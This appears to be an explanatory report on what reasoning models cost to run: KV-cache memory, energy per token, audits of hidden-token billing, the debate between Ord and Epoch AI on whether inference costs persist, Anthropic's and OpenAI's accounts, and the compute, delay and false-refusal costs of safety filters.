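The 2 stands for the key and the value. A head is one of several units in a layer that perform attention in parallel. Qwen3-32B, the mid-sized open model mentioned earlier, has 64 layers with 8 key-value heads each and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, one token takes up 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or about 0.26 megabytes. The total for 512 requests of 1,024 tokens each is 137 gigabytes, close to the 133 gigabytes given earlier.

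Suppose the model runs on a single H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 33 gigabytes, which leaves at most 47 for caches. The first row of the table uses the request from the billing example without its 8,000 thinking tokens, and the second row includes them.

| Tokens in the request | Cache per request | Requests that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.39 GB | 119 |
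| 9,500 | 2.5 GB | 18 |
| 32,768 | 8.6 GB | 5 |

In the first two cases the memory is full, so each decode step reads nearly 80 gigabytes, which takes about 24 milliseconds at the H100's rated speed of 3.35 trillion bytes a second. Each step produces one token per request, for a total of 119 tokens with short requests and 18 with long ones. A token at the end of the long chain therefore takes more than six times as much chip time as one at the end of the short answer. The difference is smaller on a real server, because most requests have not yet reached their full length.

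Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, observed the effect on busy servers. They let four reasoning models write up to 128,000 tokens and compared the first 8,000 tokens with the last 8,000. Each late token took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as an early one. The caches stayed close to the memory limit, and the number of requests running at once fell to between 19% and 37% of its starting level, but the chips still drew 78% to 94% of their initial power. Under the billing formula, customers pay the same rate for every thinking token.

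The total over a whole answer grows faster than its length, because each new token has to read the cache entries of all the tokens before it. For an input of P tokens and an output of n tokens,

cache entries read ≈ n × P + n²/2

With an input of 1,000 tokens, an output of 500 tokens needs about 0.6 million reads. An output of 8,500 tokens is 17 times as long but needs about 45 million reads, which is 71 times as many. The arithmetic of attention grows in the same way. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) cites an analysis by Vartziotis and colleagues in which these reads become the largest use of energy once outputs are long enough. Computation in the model's other layers grows only in proportion to length, so the total cost grows faster than the length but slower than its square.

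### Designs that need less cache

Model developers have found several ways to reduce this effect. Qwen3-32B already uses *grouped-query attention*, in which 64 query heads share 8 key-value heads. If each query head had its own keys and values, the cache would be eight times as large.

DeepSeek's *multi-head latent attention* stores a compressed list of 576 numbers per layer for each token instead of full keys and values. DeepSeek-R1 has 61 layers, so at two bytes per number, each token takes up 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes. That is about a quarter of the figure for Qwen3-32B, even though DeepSeek-R1 has twenty times as many parameters.

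With *sliding-window attention*, some layers attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Five out of every six layers in Google's Gemma 3 keep just the last 1,024 tokens, so their caches stop growing early in a long chain. With *sparse attention*, which DeepSeek introduced in its V3.2 models, the model selects a limited number of earlier tokens to read at each step, so it reads less of the cache but stores just as much.

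*Linear attention* and *state-space* layers save the most memory, because they replace the growing cache with a summary of fixed size. Most models that use them keep some ordinary attention layers, since a fixed summary loses detail. Qwen3-Next has 12 ordinary attention layers out of 48, with 2 key-value heads of 256 numbers each, and its cache needs about 25,000 bytes per token, less than a tenth of Qwen3-32B's figure. The cost of running these hybrids still grows faster than the chain's length, but this matters only for much longer chains.

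### Parallel attempts and search

A customer pays in full for the output of every parallel attempt, but the provider's cost depends on how it runs them. In *Sample Count Is Not Enough*, Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026) generated eight answers per question in four ways, ranging from one batch of eight to eight separate calls one after another. They tested two small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on school mathematics problems, using a dedicated Nvidia A100 chip. The table gives energy and delay (the time within which 95% of queries finished) relative to a single batch.

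| Schedule | Energy, Phi-3 | Energy, Qwen | Delay, Phi-3 | Delay, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 call of 8 answers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 calls of 4 | 1.63 | 1.66 | 1.81 | 1.97 |
| 4 calls of 2 | 2.71 | 2.86 | 3.21 | 3.57 |
| 8 calls of 1 | 4.64 | 4.86 | 5.77 | 6.12 |

The number of tokens was practically the same in every row. A batch of eight reads the weights once for all eight answers, while separate calls each read them again. In a related test, generating a batch of eight answers instead of one multiplied energy per query by only 2.0 for Phi-3 and 1.6 for Qwen, and mean delay by 1.8 and 1.5.

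These ratios probably don't carry over to a commercial service. The reserved chip had spare capacity, which a busy provider would have filled with other customers' requests. An answer generated in a separate call would share its passes with those requests, so separate calls would waste less energy, though the customer would still wait longer. The answers were also only around 250 tokens long. Eight chains with 8,000 thinking tokens each would need about 18 gigabytes of cache on Qwen3-32B, so the H100 in the earlier example could hold only two such queries.

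Load from other users also affects a query's measured energy use. Kashaniyan and Jannesari's *ATEST* (2026) reports that a query with four attempts took 122 joules on an idle A100 and 456 joules on one busy with other jobs. Part of the increase arises because the measurement counts all the energy the chip uses while the query runs, including energy spent on the other jobs.

Guided search also adds waiting time. In beam search with a separate scoring model, candidates with shorter steps have to wait for those with longer ones before scoring can start. Jeong, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving*, measured this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one question at a time. The median waiting time was about 20 to 55% of the total running time, depending on the problem set and the number of candidates, and it was longer on harder problems.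 With eight candidates, the search raised the small model's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 61% to 76%, compared with 80% for a model ten times its size.

A server can use the waiting time by letting fast candidates continue before their scores arrive, but it discards the extra work if a candidate scores badly. With four candidates per question, the average number running at once rose from about three to six, and the scoring model ran two to three times as often. Continuing early shortened the delay when the server was lightly loaded, but with more than eight questions at a time it made the server slower than plain search. Jeong and colleagues recovered much of the loss by dropping weak candidates early, sharing work between candidates with identical beginnings, and scoring in larger groups.

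### Energy per answer

Yang and Armour measured the energy use of 86 open models on busy servers. Among those that scored above 80% on recent AIME problems, a correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours of GPU energy, depending on the model and the hardware. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) estimates a median of 0.39 watt-hours for an ordinary query to Llama 3.1 405B, a large model without reasoning training. The GPU figures exclude energy used by the rest of the data center. Google has reported that its total serving energy is about 1.7 times what its active AI chips use.

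Yang and Armour compared the same model with thinking on and off in 44 cases. Thinking multiplied the energy used to run the whole test suite by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points, though eight of the 44 scores fell. The length limit explains part of these drops, because 17% of responses hit it with thinking on and 3% with thinking off. Raising the limit can take a lot of energy. For the last doubling, each additional point on the 2026 AIME took 1 watt-hour per attempt with one model and 239 watt-hours with another.

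Energy is still a small part of what the provider pays. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, even 50 watt-hours cost one cent. In one comparison by Yang and Armour, hardware that cost $24,000 to $34,000 used $500 to $1,700 of electricity a year.

Some measurements are much higher. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that the whole computer used 313 kilojoules (87 watt-hours) per AIME problem with thinking and 178 kilojoules without. Energy per token was nearly identical in the two modes, at about 30 joules, so the difference came from the number of tokens. This seems to contradict the finding that late tokens use more energy, but the machine probably handled few requests at a time. In that case, reading the weights uses most of the energy and a longer cache adds little. Measurements on lightly loaded machines are also a poor guide to the energy use of commercial services. *Energy Use of AI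 Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* reports that estimates that ignore batching and similar optimizations overstate the energy per query by a factor of 4 to 20.

### The wait for the first word

If a model hides its thinking, the user waits for

queueing + prefill + thinking tokens ÷ speed per user

before the answer begins. At 40 tokens a second, the speed in the DeepSeek-V4-Pro run described earlier, 8,000 thinking tokens take 200 seconds and the 500 visible tokens another 12 or 13. At 16 tokens a second, the economical end of the range, the thinking alone takes more than eight minutes. Many services show a running summary of the reasoning, which tells the user that something is happening but does not shorten the wait.

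The "fast mode" mentioned earlier would cut the wait from 200 seconds to 80 and raise the bill from $0.26 to $1.56. The wait also varies between runs of the same question because the length of the reasoning varies.

### Why customers can't check the count

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) notes that OpenAI and Google state in their documentation that they bill hidden thinking as output. The customer receives at most a summary of the thinking and the provider's token count. Nous Research found some of these counts unusable. For Anthropic's models, the count measured the summary instead of the original reasoning, and for others, the count of thinking tokens was higher than the total count of output tokens.

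*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three reasons unrelated to billing for providers to hide the thinking text: competitors could train their own models on it, attackers could use it to get around safety measures, and it may contain private information. But hiding it also makes overcharging hard to detect.

Researchers have proposed ways to audit token counts without showing customers the hidden reasoning. In *CoIn* (2025), the provider divides the reasoning into blocks and commits to them with a cryptographic fingerprint, so it can't change them later. An outside auditor then samples some blocks and checks whether their meaning fits the rest of the reasoning and the answer. This caught up to 94.7% of inflated counts in its developers' tests. Predictive auditing instead trains a model to estimate the reasoning's length from the question and the answer, and flags bills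 that are far from the estimate.

Hoque and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider could defeat both CoIn and predictive auditing. It could get past CoIn by submitting copies of genuine blocks, which raised the count by up to 1,469% on average. In the billing example, that would turn $0.26 into $3.79. A check for duplicates would catch exact copies, but slightly altered ones still allowed an increase of 985%. Against predictive auditing, rewriting the answer in a longer style raised the estimated length by 30%, and a provider that also supplied the auditor's training data could inflate the count by 247%. A provider could still overcharge if it published the reasoning, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. Under a third, statistical audit, this allowed an overcharge of 51%.

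These experiments show that a provider could overcharge without being caught, but they contain no evidence that any provider has done so. The audits share a weakness in that the auditor has to rely on material from the company being audited. Hoque and colleagues therefore call for evidence that the provider doesn't control, such as secure hardware that certifies what it ran, cryptographic proofs of the computation, or a third party that runs the query again. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) points out that even with an exact token count, a provider could overcharge by padding the reasoning with useless text, because the model would have generated every token on the bill.

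## Whether the extra cost will last

In the billing example above, thinking made an answer 13 times as expensive. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, expects costs of this kind to persist and grow. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, set out the following argument in November 2025:

1. Reinforcement learning improves language models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs.
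2. More reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for more inference. To match the gain from 100 times as much inference-time compute, a developer needs about 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute.
3. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but every answer needs its own inference.
4. Further progress of this kind will therefore require many more tokens per answer, and the cost of using the best models will rise with them.

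The research group Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). It largely accepts the first and third premises, doubts the figure in the second, and rejects the conclusion that the burden persists.

### Longer outputs or better reasoning

The evidence for the first premise comes from Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, which compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the model informally called Sonnet 3.6. Ord assumes that Sonnet 3.6 was the starting point for Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.7's scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the number of output tokens on a logarithmic scale. Ord uses this line to estimate what Sonnet 3.7 would score if it wrote as little as Sonnet 3.6. The difference between that estimate and Sonnet 3.6's actual score is the gain from training, with output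 length held fixed. The rest of the improvement comes from writing more, up to 30 times as much.

| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer outputs | Share from longer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice exam) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The 92% is probably too high, because a straight line can't continue as scores approach 0% or 100%. Using the same data, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier credited about half the gain to training and half to longer output. They treated Sonnet 3.7 with thinking switched off as a measure of training alone. But even then it wrote about twice as much as Sonnet 3.6, so part of the gain they credited to training came from longer output.

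All of this concerns one pair of models and only the first step from chatbot to reasoning model. The split could be different for later steps. Outsiders can't easily check this because successive public models differ in much more than their reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI agrees that the gains come largely with longer outputs, and adds that hard tasks often need more steps anyway. It also says reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference. Those tasks have no cheaper short answer to compare with, so a better comparison is what a person would charge for the same work.

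### Where the figure of 10,000 comes from

Ord reads the figure off the two o1 charts described earlier, one plotting AIME accuracy against reinforcement-learning compute and the other against inference-time compute. Both compute axes are logarithmic and span about a 100-fold range. Over that range, accuracy rises from about 33% to 66% as reinforcement-learning compute increases, and from about 20% to 80% as inference-time compute increases.

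On such a chart,

tenfold steps needed = points to gain ÷ points gained per tenfold step

Each tenfold increase in inference compute adds 30 points, so going from 20% to 80% takes two such increases, or 100 times the compute. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds about 16.5 points. Ord rounds this to half the gain from inference, so the same improvement takes four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. Without the rounding, it takes 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times the compute.

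A later OpenAI chart supports the estimate. It shows accuracy on a version of the AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, first for o1 and then for o3, or 15.5 points per increase. Token use also fits the estimate. If a tenfold increase in training is worth half a tenfold step of inference, or about a threefold increase, it should let a model reach the same score with about a third of the tokens. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 needs about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 needs about a third as many as o3 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker support because OpenAI has not published how much reinforcement learning the model received, and Ord infers another tenfold increase from the pattern itself.

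Epoch AI objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and that the slopes are based on a few points. The missing numbers matter less than this suggests, because Ord also reproduces a version of the o1 charts with relative amounts of compute marked on the axes. That version confirms the 100-fold range, although the absolute amounts remain secret.

The small number of points is a bigger problem, because a modest change in slope changes the result greatly. If the gain per step from reinforcement learning were twice as large, it would need two steps instead of four, and the 10,000 would become 100. A change of that size is possible, since Epoch AI cites a study in which a newer training method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. The study used far less compute than o1 did, so its slopes may not carry over. But OpenAI had little reason to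 economize on reinforcement learning at first, when it was a small part of the training bill, and Epoch AI thinks better algorithms and more varied practice tasks have probably improved the returns since.

That small starting point is also central to Ord's forecast. If reinforcement learning added 1% to the compute of pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) for o1 and 10% for o3, the tenfold increase raised total training compute by only 9%. A chart from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggested in July 2025 that its model Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Another tenfold increase would then raise the total from 2 times the pre-training compute to 11 times, a 5.5-fold rise, and each one after that would multiply the total by nearly ten.

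Ord therefore expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended. Ord estimates that a developer would need a million times as much reinforcement learning to get a gain as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The estimate starts from earlier research in which 100 times as much training was worth about 1,000 times as much inference, or three tenfold increases. Ord doubles these to six tenfold increases in reinforcement learning. The million is therefore even more sensitive to the slope than the 10,000 is, and would shrink to a thousand if the slope doubled.

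### A cost that more users can't dilute

The third premise is simple arithmetic:

average cost per answer = training cost ÷ number of answers + inference cost per answer

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and the model answers 100 billion questions. Training then adds one cent to the cost of each answer, or half a cent if the model answers twice as many. But if longer reasoning raises the inference cost per answer from one cent to 30, adding customers doesn't bring it down. Serving users in batches is cheaper than serving them one at a time, but a large provider already fills its batches.

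However, the formula describes a single moment, and Epoch AI's main objection is that the same answer may cost less to produce next year. It gives an example from FrontierMath, its benchmark of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at a high reasoning setting needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at a low setting needed about 5 million for the same score.

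The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, but each GPT-5.2 token costs more, so the total cost fell by a factor of only about three. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to roughly fivefold a year. This is at the lower end of Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of capability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

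### Measuring the fall in price

Seven months later, Epoch AI published a more careful measurement. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original price after a year (0.53⁴), a 13-fold fall. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), dates this trend from 2023.

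Prices for mathematics fell faster, by a factor of 16 to 19 a year, and prices for game-based puzzles fell more slowly, by a factor of 7 to 10. The rate depends even more on how long ago a model first reached a given score. The price of that score falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

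Their best-known example comes from the fast end of this range. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, 725 times less. The price fell about 80-fold a year, compared with the average of 13-fold.

Other estimates vary partly because they measure different things. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that the price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. That measure leaves out how many tokens a model writes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It also cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.2-fold on the harder 2024 AIME.

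The 13-fold rate is also an estimate of how fast customer prices have fallen, so it can't show how much the provider's own cost has fallen. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article by Roodman and Bye, asked how much of the decline comes from AI companies selling at a loss. The estimate also relies on benchmarks, which usually have short questions with checkable answers. A business also pays for failed attempts, for checking and for the people who approve the result, and these costs may not fall as quickly. Small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, which makes the price of a capability seem to fall faster than it does.

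### What makes the same answer cheaper

A provider can spend less on each token or have the model write fewer of them. Distillation lowers the cost per token by training a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one, as DeepSeek did using R1 as the large model. By the 2N rule, the 7-billion-parameter imitator needs 14 billion operations per token and R1 needs 74 billion. But the imitator is less accurate than R1, and a small model can lose its cost advantage by writing several times as many tokens, as the Qwen models in the earlier comparison did. Epoch AI expects distillation to reach a limit, because a model below a certain size probably can't be a good general agent and heavily distilled models tend to be brittle.

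Serving software also reduces the cost per token. A provider can use speculative decoding to deliver answers faster, or to serve larger batches at the same speed, which lowers the cost. Paged attention stores the KV cache in small blocks, so less memory is reserved but unused and more requests fit on a chip. Some systems compress the cache or move idle parts of it to cheaper memory.

New chips also help. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates how much agent work all the AI chips sold so far could do. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' combined arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of arithmetic speed supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. One would expect this if memory, which limits decode, improved faster than arithmetic.

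To reduce the number of tokens, developers train models to reason more briefly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was much less wordy in its reasoning than Sonnet 3.7. One way to do this is to subtract a penalty for length from the reward in reinforcement learning:

reward = 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0, minus 0.05 per thousand tokens

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, minus 0.05 for every 1,000 tokens. A right answer of 2,000 tokens earns 0.9 and one of 10,000 tokens earns 0.5, so training favors the shorter one. But a right answer of 25,000 tokens earns −0.25, less than an immediate wrong guess. With a penalty this strong, the model learns to give up on its hardest problems. A developer can avoid this by penalizing length only when a shorter attempt at the same question also succeeded.

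Effort settings let the customer pick a level, such as low or high, for each request. Part of the saving on FrontierMath comes from this, since the newer model reached the old score at its low setting. The study of 36 combinations of model, software and test found that high effort is often a waste for agents.

With adaptive thinking, the model decides how long to reason about each request. If 80% of requests need 500 thinking tokens and 20% need 8,000, a model that adapts perfectly averages 2,000 tokens per request, a quarter of what a model that always writes 8,000 uses. In practice, a model has to guess how hard a question is before solving it, and it can be wrong, as o3 was with trivial questions that resembled famous paradoxes.

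A router makes a similar prediction, but uses it to choose between models. It is usually a small classifier that sends requests that look easy to a cheap model and those that look hard to an expensive one. (Providers also route some requests for safety reasons.) The 2026 AIME results illustrate the possible saving. A perfect router would have sent the 28 problems that GPT-5.6 Terra solved to Terra, at 2.3 cents each, and the other two to Claude Fable 5, at 21.6 cents each. The average would have been about 3.6 cents per problem.

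This is a best case. The two problems that Terra missed may have been among the most expensive for Fable, whose costliest attempt was $1.99. If both cost that much, the average rises to 15 cents. A real router also sends some easy problems to Fable, which wastes money, and some hard ones to Terra, which gets them wrong.

### The price cuts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices by up to 80% in 2026, according to Woolf's article cited earlier. An 80% cut would reduce the bill in the earlier example from $0.26 to about 5 cents. The answer would still cost 13 times as much as it would without thinking, because the cut applies equally to thinking tokens and everything else.

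A cut in the price of an existing model is also weak evidence that it has become cheaper to run. The model has the same parameters and, unless the developer retrains it, writes about as many tokens. The provider may have found more efficient software or hardware, or it may have accepted a lower margin. Margins can be large enough to allow a substantial price cut, as the gap between production cost and price in the Lenovo estimate showed. *The Price of Progress* lists economic forces, along with hardware and algorithms, as a cause of falling prices.

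Customers who switched from an o3 model to GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, moved to a new model with the same GPQA score, so better training could account for some of the saving. The price alone still isn't enough to tell how much of the saving comes from technical improvements.

### Cheaper answers and larger bills

Ord and Epoch AI are partly talking about different costs. Epoch AI estimates the cost of reaching a fixed capability, such as 75% on GPQA Diamond, which falls every year. Ord is concerned with the cost of the best available result, which may need more tokens every year. In a related article, Ord examined what models cost on tasks from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Epoch AI notes that every model in that analysis was among the best available when it came out, so the analysis could not show later falls in price.

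Both trends can hold at once, as the speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, observes. Accuracy on many tasks keeps improving with spending, and any given accuracy soon gets cheaper. What a customer pays in a year is

total spending = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

If the price per token falls to a tenth, a customer whose tasks stay the same pays a tenth as much. A customer who moves to tasks that need 20 times as many tokens pays twice as much as before, and one who runs 30 times as many of the same tasks pays three times as much. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 article by the scientific software company CatalystNeuro, predicts that cheaper AI will raise spending in this way. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation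 that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal.

The extra cost is temporary for a customer with a fixed need, such as sorting invoices, but can last indefinitely for one who always wants the best available model. An AI company is closer to the second customer because it has to keep offering better models to compete.

### What Anthropic's losses consist of

Company accounts are one way to check this, although the headline losses can be misleading. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, is dated October 26. A week later, the company filed an amendment with its third-quarter results.

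In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. Computing accounts for little of that loss. $72.4 billion of it comes from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The notes rose in value with Anthropic's shares, and accounting rules treat the increase in what the company owes as a loss, even though no money leaves the company. Running the business produced an operating loss of $693 million but brought in $3.9 billion in cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) therefore calls the company profitable.

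Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter arose outside its operations. The amended filing, as quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives an operating loss of $567 million, which already includes computing costs. The other $22.7 billion or so most likely came from the notes, as in the first half. The filing therefore doesn't support the report by Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, that the net loss was "driven largely by computing costs". Computing does help explain the operating loss, which the filing attributes mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

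The operating figures are therefore the relevant comparison for Ord's argument. The table's first-quarter revenue and operating result are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures. The adjusted margin is operating profit before share-based pay and non-cash donations, as a percentage of revenue.

| Anthropic, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
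| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 11% |

Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter and 58%, or $9.9 billion, in the third, according to the Chinese business outlet TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*. According to the filing, compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. This suggests a simpler explanation for the rise than longer reasoning, though longer reasoning could also cause one.

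According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026), computing capacity that draws one megawatt of power rents for about $40 million a year on a contract of three to six months, and for $9.7 million to $18.7 million a year on a five-year contract. If Anthropic paid the short-term rate, its $5.0 billion of compute would have cost $1.2 billion to $2.3 billion on five-year terms, and the quarter would have ended with an operating profit. The saving could be smaller, since the bank HSBC estimates the rate in one of Anthropic's more flexible deals, with SpaceX, at $22 million to $50 million per megawatt a year.

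### Spending at the frontier

Over a longer period, Anthropic's spending on compute has grown while the price of a fixed capability has fallen sharply. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, traces the spending from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This confirms that cheaper answers do not reduce a frontier company's computing bill, but it doesn't confirm Ord's explanation. Spending also rises when a company wins customers or trains larger models, and the total doesn't show how much of the increase came from longer answers.

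Revenue has so far grown faster than compute. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier. Its operating loss fell from about $1.75 per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 to about 4 cents in the first half of 2026. If longer reasoning has made answers more expensive to produce, customers have been paying the extra cost.

OpenAI's accounts look worse. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion, apparently for 2025. About $40 billion of that loss again came from outside operations and looks like the revaluation of investors' holdings. But the operating loss was $20.92 billion, or $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. Nearly half of all costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute and one of its investors.

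*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, three times the figure a year earlier. By You's estimate, OpenAI's compute spending also triples each year. If both rates applied in 2026, compute still took about the same share of revenue as before, and growth alone did not bring the company closer to a profit.

Anthropic has purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion over many years, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, Rijo reports. About $448 billion of this falls due before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht. Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, often without a long-term contract. If the price of a fixed capability keeps falling 13-fold a year, Anthropic would have to sell 13 times as much of that capability each year to keep the same revenue from it. To meet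 its commitments, it needs customers to keep paying for newer models or to use far more of the old ones.

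## What a safety filter adds in computation, delay and wrong refusals

Providers spend part of their computing budget on safety filters. A filter has three main drawbacks. Its *compute overhead* is the computation it adds, as a percentage of what the model uses without the filter. Its *delay* is the extra time the user waits. Its *false refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests it blocks.

### Three costs that come apart

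A filter can use little computation and still be slow. Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter guard model, reads a conversation and writes a label of about three tokens. GuardReasoner-8B is the same size but writes out its reasons first, about 285 tokens in all. By the 2N rule, checking a 1,000-token question and a 500-token answer takes about 24 trillion operations for Llama Guard and 29 trillion for GuardReasoner, only 19% more. But when Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) timed the two in *REALGUARD*, GuardReasoner took 27 times as long per check, because it generates all its extra tokens during decode, one at a time.

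A fast filter can still flag harmless questions. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, tested a model with 322 million parameters on 238 harmless legal questions in Chinese, such as whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime under a particular article. The model took about 23 milliseconds per question on a Huawei Ascend 910C chip, processing one question at a time, and wrongly flagged 85 of them (35.7%). After training on similar questions, it flagged only one (0.4%). The share of violations it missed also fell, from 15.4% to 1.6%, while its size and speed hardly changed.

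The low rate did not carry over to other traffic. On a broader safety test, the retrained model wrongly flagged 27% of harmless questions, slightly more than before retraining. Adding 458 general examples to the training data lowered this to 20%. A filter's false refusal rate depends on the kind of traffic, so a provider has to measure it on its own traffic.

### Overhead and share of total compute

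Companies sometimes give the cost of a filter as a share of all the computation they use, which is always a smaller number than the overhead. If the model uses M operations and the filter uses F, then

overhead o = F/M

share s = F/(M + F) = o/(1 + o)

and, in the other direction, o = s/(1 − s). The two are nearly equal when the filter is cheap, since an overhead of 1% is a share of 0.99%. They diverge as it gets more expensive. A filter that uses as much computation as the model has an overhead of 100% but a share of only 50%.

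The highest share of total computation that OpenAI has reported for its reasoning filter is 16%. At that share, the filter adds about 19% (0.16/0.84) to the computation needed to answer users. A provider that needs 1,000 chips to answer its users would need about 1,190 to run the filter as well.

### Where a filter can sit

The delay users notice depends on where the provider places the filter and how fast it runs. Suppose a model takes one second to produce its first word and then writes 40 tokens a second, so it finishes a 500-token answer in 13.5 seconds. Suppose also that each filter check takes 0.8 seconds and that, if the filter checks the answer in pieces, each piece is 200 characters, or about 50 tokens.

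| What the filter checks | First words appear after | What can get out first |
|---|---|---|
| The request, before the model starts | 1.8 s | A harmful answer to a request that looks harmless |
| The request, while the model starts | 1.0 s | The same |
| Each piece of the answer, before release | 3.0 s | Earlier pieces that looked harmless on their own |
| Each piece of the answer, after release | 1.0 s | About 80 tokens |
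| The finished answer, before release | 14.3 s | Only what the filter misses |
| The finished answer, afterwards | 1.0 s | The entire answer |

If a filter runs before the main model starts, the user waits for the whole check, but a blocked request uses none of the main model's computation. Linear probes can't be used at this stage because they read the main model's activations, which don't exist yet. A separate filter can also check requests to another company's model.

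**While the model starts.** The provider sends the request to the filter and the model at the same time and holds the first words until the filter has finished. The user's extra wait is

extra delay = check time − time to first token, or zero if this is negative

In the DeepSeek-V4-Pro run described earlier, the first token took 4.25 seconds, so even a very slow check of the request, run while the model worked, would have added almost no delay. Running both at once wastes computation when the filter blocks a request the model has already started on.

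**On the answer as it streams.** The size of the pieces matters here. Small pieces reach the user sooner but need more checks. If the filter rereads the whole answer each time, an answer of n tokens in pieces of c tokens makes it read

tokens read ≈ n²/2c + n/2

A filter that checks a 500-token answer every 12.5 tokens, rereading it from the start each time, processes 10,250 tokens, about 20 times as many as in a single check at the end. Keeping the filter's KV cache between checks avoids most of this rereading. The filter also has to keep up with the model, which at 40 tokens a second writes 12.5 tokens in 0.31 seconds. A check that takes 0.06 seconds is fast enough. If each check takes 0.8 seconds, the delay grows with every piece unless several checks run at once.

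Running more checks also raises the chance of a wrong refusal. If each of 40 checks wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless text, and the errors are independent, the filter interrupts 1 − 0.999^40, or 3.9%, of harmless answers. The real figure would be lower, because successive checks cover much of the same text and tend to make the same errors.

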